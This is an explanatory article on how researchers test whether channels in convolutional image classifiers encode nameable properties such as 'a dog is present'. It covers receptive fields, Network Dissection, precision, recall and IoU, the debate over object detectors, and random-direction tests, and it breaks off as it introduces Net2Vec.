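# Do deeper convolutional feature maps encode properties people can name, such as "a dog is present", and how is this tested?

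## Feature maps and four senses of "encodes"

A convolutional neural network classifies images by passing them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the ones it receives, and the last layer produces a score for each category. Training, not a programmer, sets the rules for the layers in between, adjusting them over many labelled examples until the scores are mostly right. This leaves open what the intermediate numbers stand for, if anything. Researchers who examine the later layers often find patterns such as one measurement, out of a few hundred, for which nearly all the images with the largest values contain a dog.

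People who say that the measurement means "a dog is present" could be making at least four different claims, and good evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. Knowing what the measurement is helps to distinguish these claims.

### From pixels to a feature map

A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of learned weights. The layer places a grid over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath, and adds up the products plus a learned constant, which the example below sets to zero. It then slides the grid along and repeats the calculation at each new position. Any sum below zero becomes zero.

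Take an image three pixels high and four wide, where 0 is black and 1 is white, with a white stripe in the third column, and a filter two pixels square:

$$\text{image}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{filter}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The filter fits in three positions across and two down. The sums, before and after the threshold at zero, are

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&2&-2\\0&2&-2\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0&2&0\\0&2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

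The grid on the right is the feature map. This filter responds where the picture goes from dark to light, from left to right. The stripe's right edge goes from light to dark, so the filter gave −2 there and the threshold set that to 0.

A channel is one filter together with its responses, and papers also call it a unit, neuron or filter. AlexNet, a 2012 network used often in this research, has 96 channels in its first layer, each with a 55 × 55 map, and 256 in its fifth and last convolutional layer (conv5), each with a 13 × 13 map (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014, *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*). Filters after the first layer slide over many feature maps from the layer below at once, rather than over pixels, so a second-layer filter can respond to an edge in one map next to a patch of colour in another. Conv5 represents a single photograph as 256 × 13 × 13 = 43,264 numbers,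 and a claim about "the dog channel" concerns 169 of them.

### How much of the image one position covers

The receptive field of a position in a feature map is the region of the image that can affect the number there. Pixels outside it make no difference at all. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give its width as

$$r = 1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i$$

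where $k_l$ is the width of the filter in layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the stride, the number of places the filter in layer $i$ moves at each step. Three layers of 3 × 3 filters with a stride of one give 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 pixels. Raise the first layer's stride to two and the answer is 1 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 11. In full-sized networks this adds up quickly: 195 pixels for AlexNet, 212 for the later VGG-16 and 483 for ResNet-50, which is wider than the images such networks usually take in.

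The region that matters in practice is smaller than these figures, because pixels near the centre of a receptive field reach the output along many more paths than pixels near the rim. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) analysed simplified networks in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* and found that influence falls away from the centre roughly along a bell curve. The width of the region with real influence grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical width grows linearly.

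Zhou and colleagues had already measured the gap between theoretical and actual receptive fields in AlexNet. They took the images that gave a channel its highest responses, covered one 11 × 11 patch at a time (about 5,000 covered copies of each image) and recorded how much the response changed. For conv5 after pooling, the theoretical field is 195 pixels wide, but the measured field averaged about 70, roughly a tenth of the area of a 224-pixel input. So a late channel labeled "dog" may well depend on a muzzle or a stretch of fur, in which case "a dog is present" is an inference from a part to the whole.

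Later layers respond to more complicated things, partly because each position covers more of the image and partly because each filter combines patterns that earlier filters detect. Zhou and colleagues showed paid workers the 60 images with the highest responses for each channel, with the responsible regions marked, and asked them to name a common theme. The themes were more often simple elements and colours in the early layers, and objects and scenes in the later ones. This result covers only the channels where workers judged that more than 75% of the images fitted the theme, which was about 60% of the channels in each layer.

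### One number per image

A property here is a yes-or-no description that people can apply to an image or a region, such as "a dog is present". A feature map is 169 numbers. To compare it with a property, researchers usually reduce the map to its maximum or its mean, and the choice can change which of two images ranks higher. If a small dog in the corner of a photograph gives a response of 50 at four positions and 0 at the other 165, the maximum is 50 and the mean is about 1.2. A picture of a lawn that gives 5 at every position has a maximum and a mean of 5, so it ranks well below the dog photograph by maximum but above it by mean.

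### Four claims

With that in place, "this network encodes dogs" could be any of the following:

- (a) The property can be read from the whole layer, using all its channels together.
- (b) One channel's top-activating images, the ones with its highest responses in some dataset, share the property.
- (c) The channel is a detector: its response separates images with dogs from images without them over its whole range, and not just at the top.
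- (d) The network uses the channel's response to dogs in producing its output.

**Readable from the layer, but not from any channel's top images.** Imagine two channels with these responses:

| Image | Channel A | Channel B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Cat | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Car | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Both channels respond most strongly to images of cats, but A minus B picks out dogs perfectly. A weighted combination of channels like this one is called a direction. A single channel is also a direction, with all the weight on that channel. Researchers usually test for readability with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns the weights from labelled images.

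There is evidence of this in real networks. *Net2Vec* (2018) cites earlier work in which most object classes in the PASCAL image collection needed more than a few channels for good classification. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues mixed the 256 channels of conv5 with a random rotation. This loses no information, because a later layer can undo the rotation, but the number of distinct labelled concepts that matched a single channel fell by 80%.

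**Shared by the top images, but not a detector.** Suppose a channel responds strongly to dogs that face the camera but hardly at all to dogs that are in profile, asleep or half behind a sofa. Its 60 top images are all dogs, but it is a very poor dog detector because it misses most dogs. Precision and recall measure these two things separately. If the channel "flags" every image that it responds to above a chosen threshold, precision is the share of flagged images that have the property, and recall is the share of images with the property that get flagged. Finding dogs in all 60 top images shows perfect precision at a very high threshold but leaves recall unknown.

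In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) ran AlexNet on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. For one unit, 59 of the top 60 images were Monarch butterflies, well above the 75% threshold that Zhou and colleagues had used in 2014. But the dataset held 1,241 Monarch images that the network classified correctly, so those 59 amount to a recall of about 5%, and 72 Monarch images produced no response. This unit is in a layer after the convolutions and gives one number per image instead of a map, but the arithmetic is the same. They also tested channel 183 in conv5. Volunteers said "dogs" when shown artificial images generated to maximize its response, and the real photograph with the highest response was a flat-coated retriever. But the category with the highest average response was "monitor", ahead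 of every dog breed in ImageNet.

Top images also don't settle how broad a channel's property is. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a dataset of six pictures (dog, cat, dog, bear, monkey, flamingo) and a channel that is active on the first three. The table compares four candidate descriptions of this channel. Its last column gives intersection over union (IoU), the number of images where the channel is active and the property is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true.

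| Proposed property | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone who looks only at the active images sees three pets, which are also three animals, and has no way to choose. The bear, the monkey and the flamingo settle it, and they are exactly the pictures that a gallery of top images leaves out. (Oikarinen and colleagues attach the words precision and recall the other way round, which is worth knowing before comparing their figures with anyone else's.)

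The top images also don't have to share a single property. A channel is polysemantic if it responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated properties. In GoogLeNet, another image classifier, Zhou, Bau and colleagues describe one channel that responds to horses and dogs and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. They call these generalisations, and "four-legged animal" would cover horses and dogs. So whether a channel counts as polysemantic depends partly on how hard someone looks for a single description that fits.

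It is not settled how accurate a channel must be to count as a detector. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) describe a channel in a VGG-16 network trained to classify scenes without object labels. Network Dissection, their method for comparing channels with labelled objects, matched the channel to airplanes. They then applied a simple threshold to its maximum response on ImageNet photographs that were not used in training. This separated airplanes from everything else with 85.6% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on airplane images and on all other images. The channel therefore seems to be an airplane detector, but Gale and colleagues, who studied similar networks, conclude that they contain no object detectors.

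Much of the gap between them comes from how rare airplanes are. They fill two of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Suppose the channel is right 85.6% of the time on both kinds of image, and take 100,000 images spread evenly across the categories. It flags about 171 of the 200 airplanes, but also about 14,400 other pictures. Its precision is therefore roughly 1%, even though it carries a good deal of information about airplanes. Gale and colleagues grant that where to draw the line is "a terminological point", so a claim that a channel is or isn't an airplane detector means little without the threshold, the recall and the share of airplanes in the test images.

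Any such score should be computed on held-out images that played no part in forming the hypothesis or choosing between hypotheses. If someone names a channel "dog" after looking at its top 60 images, the name will fit those 60 very well. Oikarinen and colleagues require this separation. The score also needs a null comparison, which is the same analysis run where the claimed structure cannot exist, for instance after shuffling the labels among the images. Bau and colleagues scored each channel against 1,825 labelled concepts and kept the best match. Even for a channel of pure noise, the best of 1,825 scores will be higher than a typical one, and the shuffled run gives an estimate of how much higher.

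**A detector the network doesn't use.** A network that sorts photographs of rooms into kitchens, bedrooms and so on might have a channel that accurately tracks dogs in new images, whether its response is faint or strong. But because dogs appear in every kind of room, the later layers might give that channel almost no weight, and deleting it would not change any output. Even perfect precision and recall would not reveal this, because they measure only how well the channel matches the image, not how later layers use it. Bau and colleagues raise the same question about a channel that responds to trees, which might reflect a spurious correlation or play a causal role in how the network handles scenes. Finding out requires an intervention such as ablation, in which the experimenter switches the channel off and observes the output.

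The four claims run from weaker to stronger in that each can hold when the next one fails, but a stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones. A channel can matter to the output without being much of a detector. For example, a channel that responds to only one dog in ten may still change the network's score for that dog. Gale and colleagues mention an ablation study in which removing the most selective units tended to hurt recognition of the matching category more than recognition of other categories. They accept that result but deny that such units should be called detectors.

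## Comparing channels with labelled objects

Between 2014 and 2020, several groups tried to match channels in image classifiers to things people can name. They first relied on people looking at pictures, then scored the matches automatically against labelled images. By 2020, the groups disagreed about whether the matches were meaningful.

### A name from sixty pictures

In 2014 Zhou and colleagues compared two versions of AlexNet, one trained to sort ImageNet photographs by object and the other trained to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or bookstore. The photographs used to train the scene network had no object labels.

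In the naming task described earlier, the worker typed a theme for a channel's 60 top-activating images, marked the images that didn't fit, and filed the theme under one of six headings, from simple elements and colours to objects and scenes. To check attention, the researchers added three images with strongly negative scores, and workers couldn't submit the form without marking those as misfits. A channel with ten misfits among its 60 images had a precision of 50/60, or 0.83.

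Gale and colleagues later described the 0.75 cut-off as the definition of an object detector. This is slightly inaccurate, because the 60% of channels that passed it include channels for colours and textures.

Many channels in the last convolutional layer still matched objects. In the scene network, 141 of the 256 did. Of these, 15 matched buildings, nine matched people at different sizes or doing different things, and six each matched a particular type of lamp. In the ImageNet network, 15 channels matched dogs and several more matched dogs' legs or bodies. So even if a channel that matches an object does encode it, this network encodes dogs in many channels rather than one.

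The objects that channels in the scene network detected were mostly useful for recognising scenes. The number of channels per object correlated at 0.84 with how often the object was the most informative one for recognising a type of scene, but only at 0.54 with how often it appears in scene photographs.

The task is weak because the worker judged the name on the same pictures that had suggested it, and because pictures ranked below the top 60 didn't count. Zhou and colleagues did check lower-ranked pictures for some objects. They drew precision-recall curves on 8,220 scene photographs in which people had outlined the objects, and judged that many of the channels performed very well. But their main counts are based on the galleries.

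### Network Dissection, step by step

Having people name every channel is slow. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) instead used a collection of labelled images called Broden, which merges several older collections and covers 1,197 concepts. Most of the labels apply to single pixels, and one pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on the leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels apply to whole images.

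The procedure for one channel is:

1. Run every image through the network and store the channel's feature map.
2. Pool the responses from all positions in all images, and set the threshold $T$ so that only the top 0.5% exceed it.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the labelled image, filling in the values between neighbouring positions by interpolation.
4. Flag every pixel where the enlarged map reaches $T$.
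5. For each concept, compute the intersection over union of the flagged pixels and the labelled pixels over the whole collection.
6. Give the channel the concept with the highest IoU, and count the channel as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

In symbols, with $M_k(x)$ for the pixels of image $x$ that channel $k$ flags and $L_c(x)$ for the pixels labelled with concept $c$,

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

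The sums include only images that have labels of the same kind as $c$, so responding to a dog in an image that has no object labels doesn't lower a channel's score.

An example small enough to work out by hand has three images, each a single row of nine pixels, and a channel with three positions centred on pixels 1, 5 and 9. The threshold $T$ is 5. In the first image, the channel's responses are 0, 8 and 4. Interpolation turns these into 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, so the channel flags pixels 4 to 8. The dog fills pixels 6 to 9, so three pixels are in both sets and six are in at least one. The second image has no dog, and responses of 0, 0 and 6 flag only the last pixel. The third has a dog five pixels wide, but the responses are 0, 4 and 0, so no pixel reaches the threshold.

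| Image | Flagged | Dog | Both | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 6 | 9 | 3 | 12 |

The IoU is 3/12 = 0.25. It would be 0.5 for the first image alone, but the false alarm in the second and the missed dog in the third lower it.

That toy channel gets half of its flagged pixels wrong and misses two thirds of the dog pixels, yet its IoU is about six times the cut-off. The cut-off of 0.04 is low, since a flagged region and a labelled region of the same size need to share only about 8% of their pixels to reach it. It is still well above what chance would produce for any one concept. Two unrelated regions that each cover 0.5% of the pixels would have an IoU of about 0.0025. Bau and colleagues, who used the cut-off mainly to rank networks, note that moving it changes how many channels count as detectors but leaves the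 ranking stable.

A much higher minimum score would rule out concepts that cover large areas, because the flagged pixels make up only about 0.5% of the total. A concept that covers 5% of all pixels can't score above 0.1 even if every flagged pixel is correct, and one that covers more than 12.5% can't reach 0.04. The threshold in step 2 therefore partly determines which names a channel can get. Zhou, Bau and colleagues varied this threshold in the journal version of the same work and found that looser thresholds favoured colours, textures and large regions. They show one channel that matches paintings and another that matches horses at the strict threshold, but the best label for both at a loose threshold is "brown".

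Very different channels can also have the same IoU. Suppose one channel flags the muzzle of every dog and nothing else, and the muzzle is a tenth of the dog. Its IoU for "dog" is 0.1. Another channel that flags the whole body of one dog in ten, and nothing else, also has an IoU of 0.1. The first channel would pick out every picture with a dog in it, while the second would miss 90% of them.

### What the labels looked like by layer

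Bau and colleagues confirmed the pattern from 2014. Colours and textures dominate the first two layers of AlexNet, and more objects and parts appear by the fifth. They also asked whether people would accept the automatic labels. Earlier raters had written short descriptions of each channel in the scene-trained AlexNet, and a channel counted as interpretable if people agreed that its description was valid. New raters then saw 15 top-activating images with the responsible patches highlighted, plus a phrase, and voted on whether the phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from people and some from Network Dissection, and the raters didn't know which. Zhou, Bau and colleagues give the breakdown:

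| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Interpretable channels | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| – colours and textures | 55 | 98 | 108 | 91 | 35 |
| – objects | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Approval of human descriptions | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Approval of automatic labels | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

The 71% in the last column applies only to the 194 interpretable channels, so it represents about 138 channels, or 54% of the layer. The automatic labels did better on objects (75%) than on textures (39%), where the human descriptions reached 96%. Some mismatches are arguable. For example, people called one conv4 channel "windows" and the algorithm chose "chequered", but both descriptions could fit the same pictures.

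These ratings are weaker evidence than they seem because the raters saw only top-activating images. The ratings confirm that the label fits the top of the channel's range, which was also tested with the 60-picture galleries.

Deeper networks matched more distinct concepts, with ResNet ahead of VGG and AlexNet last, and networks trained on scenes matched more than those trained on ImageNet. Retraining a network on a different task also changed which concepts its channels matched. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues continued training an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on scenes, a channel that had matched white dogs came to match waterfalls, and two other dog channels came to match horses and cows. When a network trained on scenes was retrained on ImageNet, several channels came to match dogs. This fits the 2014 finding that channels tend to match whatever helps with the task.

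In 2020 Bau and colleagues ran an updated version of this comparison on a scene-trained VGG-16. They flagged the top 1% of responses instead of the top 0.5%, scored matches on held-out images, and took the labels from a second network that divides pictures into objects and parts. The 512 channels in the last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. These are counts of concepts, and the number of matching channels is higher because several channels can match the same concept, such as "airplane" or "head". Two layers earlier the figures were 28 objects, 25 parts, 9 materials and 8 colours, so the number of parts peaked slightly earlier in the network than the number of whole objects.

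Using a network to supply the labels introduces errors. The labelling network's mean IoU on objects was only 23.4%, so some of the disagreement between a channel and a label probably comes from errors in the label. The airplane channel described earlier had an IoU of 0.09. It resembles the muzzle channel more than the channel that misses nine dogs in ten, because it outlines airplanes poorly but its peak response is informative about whether one is present.

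Randomly mixing AlexNet's channels removed 80% of the matched concepts, so the cut-off isn't so low that anything passes. The 20% that remained are a reason for caution about any single label.

### Three counts of the same parts

The verdict depends on the test, and this is clearest in a study of object parts, such as a cat's ear or a bicycle's wheel. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) checked 105 labelled parts from 16 kinds of object against an AlexNet retrained to locate objects. The test was lenient. They gave the network only the region around each object, from images it had been trained on. For each part, they searched for the best combination of channels and fitted a correction that moved and resized each channel's detection to suit the part.

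Every local peak in a feature map counted as a detection, however weak, and a detection was correct if its box overlapped the true box with an IoU of at least 0.4. Results were scored by average precision, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds into one number from 0 to 100. The best single channel per part averaged 9.0 in the first layer and 19.0 in the fifth. Combining channels raised the fifth-layer average to 24.2. Without the correction to the boxes, the fifth-layer average for single channels was only 6.1.

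They then counted the parts that "emerge" in the fifth layer in three ways:

| Criterion | Parts that pass, out of 105 |
|---|---|
| Average precision above 30 | 34 |
| Recall above 50%, ignoring false alarms | 71 |
| People see the part in at least 7 of a channel's top 10 images | 59 |

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that some combinations of the network's channels cover many parts but also respond to many other things. They suggest that earlier papers reported parts so readily because their findings were based on only a few strong responses. Scores were higher for large parts than for small ones. One channel scored 53.9 for cats' heads, while the best channel for cats' eyes scored 4.3.

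The human test also measured how many channels people could interpret. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues showed annotators each channel's top 10 images within one kind of object at a time. On average, 7% of the 256 channels matched a part of that object, 13% matched a background, a colour or something else, and 78% matched nothing the annotators could identify. This result is much less encouraging than the 60% from 2014, but the question was different, since a channel that responds to wheels would not be expected to show a theme in pictures of cats. Looking within each kind of object also revealed patterns that a single gallery could hide, such as a channel that responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats.

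### The case against object detectors

Gale and colleagues tested whether several measures agreed when applied to the same channels and units. They ran AlexNet on ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training photographs and kept the 721,536 it classified correctly. They analysed 233 channels of conv5 and almost 5,000 units from the next two layers.

The main example is the Monarch unit described earlier, fc6.1199, which has a precision of 0.98 on its top 60 images and a recall of 5%. Its response to Monarchs ranges from 0 to 95, with a mean of 39, so there is no level that Monarchs typically reach and other images don't. Another unit, fc7.255, was the best in the network at ranking Monarchs above other images, but it placed only 8% of them above its highest-ranked non-Monarch image.

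**Class selectivity.** This measure, which other researchers had used to find selective units, compares the mean response to one category, $\mu_A$, with the mean response to everything else, $\mu_{\neg A}$:

$$\frac{\mu_A-\mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A+\mu_{\neg A}}$$

Class selectivity is 0 if a unit's average response to a category equals its average response to other pictures, and 1 if the unit doesn't respond to anything outside the category. Unit fc6.1199 scores 0.92 for Monarchs because its average response to them is 24 times its average response to other pictures. But a unit that responds to a single Monarch and nothing else would score 1. Unit fc7.31 scores 0.94, the highest in any hidden layer, yet only 11 of its top 100 images come from one category. Unit fc7.0 scores 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common category among its top images is the orangutan. A high score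 evidently doesn't mean that the unit is selective for one thing.

Gale and colleagues also used a second network to generate 100 artificial pictures for each unit, optimised to make that unit respond strongly. Five or six volunteers looked at each panel of 100 and decided whether the pictures shared an object, animal or place, and if so which.

| | conv5 | fc6 | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers | 21.7% | 21.0% | 71.2% |
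| Units where at least 80% said yes | 4.3% | 3.1% | 59.3% |
| Of those, named object matches the top photograph | 34.1% | 23.3% | 95.4% |
| Of those, named object matches the most selective category | 0% | 18.9% | 94.6% |

The method works in the output layer, where the correct answers are known because each unit represents one category by design. In conv5, the method rarely produced a name, and the names seldom agreed with the other measures. Volunteers named channel conv5.183, the earlier example, "dogs", while class selectivity gave "monitor".

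Some of these results are less negative than they seem. Volunteers had to answer "no" if the pictures shared only a colour, shape or texture, so the 4.3% can't be compared directly with the 60% from 2014. The 0% in the last row is based on only about 11 channels. The labels "dogs" and "monitor" can also both be right for conv5.183. Suppose a channel has an activation of 50 for one dog image in ten and 0 for the rest, for a mean of 5, and an activation of 6 for every monitor image. Its top images are all dogs, but its most selective category is monitors, because the first measure depends on the highest activations and the second on category means. However, conv5.183 can't be a channel that responds to dogs in general and to little else.

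### False alarms and rare categories

The most striking number in the paper is a false-alarm rate of over 99%. It comes from informedness, which is defined for a given category and threshold as

$$\text{informedness}=\text{recall}+\text{specificity}-1$$

where specificity is the share of pictures outside the category that stay below the threshold. A random guess scores 0 and a perfect detector scores 1. For each unit, Gale and colleagues searched for the category and threshold with the highest value. Unit fc6.1199 reached 0.82 for Monarchs, and a unit numbered 3290 reached 0.91. At those thresholds, they report, both had false-alarm rates above 99%.

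This can't be the false-alarm rate as their methods section defines it, which is the proportion of items outside the category that are above the threshold. On the usual reading, that rate is 1 minus specificity, and rearranging the formula gives

$$\text{false-alarm rate}=\text{recall}-\text{informedness}$$

Recall can't exceed 1, so the rate is at most 0.18 for the first unit and 0.09 for the second. The 99% figure is the share of flagged pictures that aren't Monarchs, or 1 minus precision, as the text after it explains. But the label suggests that a unit flags nearly all other pictures, when it correctly excludes most of them.

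As with the airplane channel, the difference comes from how rare the category is. Monarchs are 1,241 of 721,536 pictures, or 0.17%. Since 72 of them get no response from fc6.1199, its recall is at most 1,169/1,241 = 0.94, and its false-alarm rate at most 0.94 − 0.82 = 0.12. Take both at their maximum:

| | Monarchs | Other pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,241 | 720,295 |
| Flagged | 1,169 | about 87,900 |

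About 98.7% of the flagged pictures are false alarms, which is close to the reported "over 99%", though rounding doesn't quite account for the gap. Changing only the mix of pictures, to 1,000 Monarchs and 1,000 others, would raise the precision to 89%, because the same unit with the same threshold would flag 942 of the Monarchs and 122 of the others.

Gale and colleagues suggest that a unit might reasonably be called a "detector" if some threshold gives more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. For Monarchs, this means flagging at least 621 of them and fewer than that number of the 720,295 other pictures, which is a false-alarm rate below 0.09%. This is a demanding standard for one unit in the middle of a network, since even AlexNet as a whole put only a little over half of the 1.3 million photographs in the right category.

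However, the base rate doesn't explain everything, because recall doesn't depend on how many other pictures there are. In a balanced test, the top 60 images would still hold 5% of the Monarchs, and 72 Monarchs would still produce no response. Gale and colleagues' argument about recall is therefore well supported.

### A perfect dog channel, tested on one breed

A second problem affects dogs. To approximate the 2014 method without paying workers, Gale and colleagues took each unit's top 60 images and found the largest share that came from a single ImageNet category. Workers in 2014 could write "dog", but ImageNet only has categories for separate breeds, such as the flat-coated retriever, so a unit that responds to dogs of many breeds can score low.

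Imagine a channel that gives the same strong response to every dog and no response to anything else. For round numbers, let 120 of the 1,000 categories be breeds, all categories being the same size. Score this channel as a detector for one breed:

| Measure | Result for one breed |
|---|---|
| Recall | 1 |
| Precision over all flagged pictures | 1/120 = 0.8% |
| Precision on the top 60 | usually about 3/60 = 5% |
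| False-alarm rate | 119/999 = 12% |
| Informedness | 0.88 |
| Class selectivity | 0.79 |

This flawless dog channel fails the 0.75 rule because 99.2% of the pictures it flags count as false alarms. Even with 50 breeds, precision over all flagged pictures would be only 2%.

High informedness with 99% of flagged pictures outside the category could therefore come from either a perfect detector of something broader or a mediocre detector of the narrow category. This weakens the general conclusion that AlexNet has no object detectors, because the 15 dog channels from 2014 would have looked unselective in this analysis however good they were.

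A broader label explains the individual examples less well. If fc6.1199 detected butterflies or insects in general, the Monarchs with no response would count against that label just as much, because Monarchs are butterflies and insects too. If conv5.183 detected dogs, its average response to every breed would be higher than its average response to monitors.

### Buses with the categories pooled

One experiment by Gale and colleagues avoids the breed problem. They pooled ImageNet's three bus categories (school bus, trolleybus and minibus) and tested every channel that Network Dissection had labelled "bus" in one layer of each of three networks. These were a VGG-16 and a GoogLeNet, both trained on scenes, and a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. The test set had 100,000 photographs, including 300 of buses.

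One of the two best-matched VGG-16 channels, with an IoU of 0.15, responded to 99% of the bus pictures and 49% of the others. Its mean response was 158 for buses and 15 for the rest. Of the 100 images that activated it most, 53 showed buses. The highest such count for any channel in the three networks was 58.

Gale and colleagues count this as a failure, because at least 42 of each channel's top 100 images weren't of buses and no channel reached 0.75. But a channel unrelated to buses would have an average of 0.3 bus images in its top 100, so 53 is about 180 times the number expected by chance. Those 53 are 18% of the 300 bus images, and a top 100 could include at most 33% of them. The channel clearly carries a lot of information about buses, although nearly half of the images that activate it most don't show one.

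Other channels did far worse. In the ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet, the bus channel with the highest IoU, 0.11, had no buses among the 100 pictures that activated it most, and the same was true of seven of the other 24 bus channels listed for that network. The rarity of buses can't explain this, since the VGG-16 channel did far better on the same mix of pictures. For these channels, a label that passed the 0.04 cut-off on one collection poorly predicted which pictures would produce the strongest responses in another.

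Network Dissection's scores support the claim that many late channels overlap with a nameable object more than an arbitrary mixture of channels does, and for the best channels this also holds on new photographs. The scores don't show that the label describes what a channel responds to at every activation level. Gale and colleagues' results show that top images and class selectivity can both overstate how well a unit separates a category, but their stronger claim, that these networks have no object detectors, depends on a demanding standard and mostly on narrow categories. A matching test for the dog channels of 2014 would pool all the breeds and report recall and precision at several thresholds, along with the share of test pictures that show dogs.

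## Single channels, combined channels and random directions

Network Dissection and most related studies scored channels one at a time. That only makes sense if a single channel is more likely to encode "a dog is present" than some other weighted combination of the same layer's responses. A layer with 256 channels allows infinitely many combinations, and each one ranks images from highest to lowest just as a channel does. If an arbitrary combination gives equally convincing results, finding dogs in a channel's top-ranked images is no reason to think that the channel is special.

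### The top images of random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, put this to the test. Write $\phi(x)$ for the list of responses that a layer gives to image $x$. The usual way to study unit $i$ is to look for the images at or near the maximum of

$$x'=\underset{x\in\mathcal I}{\arg\max}\;\langle \phi(x),e_i\rangle$$

Here $\mathcal I$ is a set of images that played no part in training, and $e_i$ is a list with a 1 in position $i$ and 0 everywhere else. The angle brackets mean "multiply the matching entries and add up the products", so the formula picks the image with the highest response in unit $i$. Szegedy and colleagues then replaced $e_i$ with a list of random weights $v$:

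$$x'=\underset{x\in\mathcal I}{\arg\max}\;\langle \phi(x),v\rangle$$

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) compares the images that most strongly activate single units with those that most strongly activate random directions, which are random weighted combinations of units. The tests used a small convolutional network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, and AlexNet. To the researchers, the top images for random directions looked as coherent as those for single units. In the digit network, the top images for one random direction were all 2s, and those for another were almost all 5s. The researchers concluded that the meaning lies in the space of responses as a whole rather than in individual units.

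The evidence for this is thin. It consists of a few rows of pictures that the researchers judged by eye, without independent raters or counts. Their captions are also too broad. They describe one unit as sensitive to an "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", and many digits have one or the other.

We should also expect the top images for a random direction to look alike, because a trained layer gives similar images similar lists of responses, and any weighted sum of similar lists gives similar totals. If a picture of a black retriever ranks at the top of a random direction, pictures of other black dogs will tend to rank near it. This is evidence that the layer places similar images close together, but not that the direction represents any particular property.

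### Rotating the layer

Zhou, Bau and colleagues replied with the rotation test mentioned earlier, which replaced the channels of conv5 with random directions at right angles to one another. If channels were no better than random directions, the number of matched concepts should have stayed about the same, but it fell by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced the number less. Ten more full rotations of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, also lowered the count. It fell more in the scene network, which had more matches to begin with.

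The rotated layer was about as useful for classifying scenes. The layers up to conv5 were frozen and the rest retrained from scratch, once on the original responses and once on the rotated ones. Accuracy was 50.3% before retraining, and afterward it was 51.9% with the original responses and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

Training probably favours channels over arbitrary directions because the network applies a threshold at zero to each channel separately. Rotating the responses before that step would change the result. Zhou, Bau and colleagues also found far fewer matches in a network trained with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's responses during training. They suspect that batch normalisation lets training rotate the axes more freely, but they didn't test this.

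Both findings can be true, because Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the highest responses while Network Dissection scores a direction over a whole collection. Imagine a layer with one perfect dog channel and one perfect cat channel. There are 100 dog images, with responses spread evenly from 0.1 to 10 in the dog channel, and 100 cat images spread the same way in the cat channel. Now take the direction that adds 0.8 times the dog channel to 0.6 times the cat channel, and flag every image above 3:

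| | Dog channel | Mixed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs among the top 25 images | 25 | 25 |
| Dogs flagged | 70 | 63 |
| Cats flagged | 0 | 50 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.56 |
| IoU for "dog" | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The two galleries are equally pure because 25 dogs score above 6 in the mixed direction and no cat can. At lower scores, cats and dogs mix. The mixing is much worse in a random rotation of conv5, which blends 256 channels instead of two, with a typical weight of 1/16 on each. Zhou, Bau and colleagues show a real case in which the top patches of one rotated direction look like a consistent set of heads, but the direction has a lower IoU for "head" than the best single channel.

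The rotation test leaves open whether some carefully chosen direction would beat the channels.

### Fitting a direction to each concept

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi searched for such directions using the labelled Broden images from Network Dissection, mostly with an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For each of 682 concepts with outlined pixels, they learned one weight per channel. At each position of the feature maps, a channel counts as "on" if its response is above its Network Dissection threshold $T_k$. The weighted votes of the channels that are on give a score between 0 and 1:

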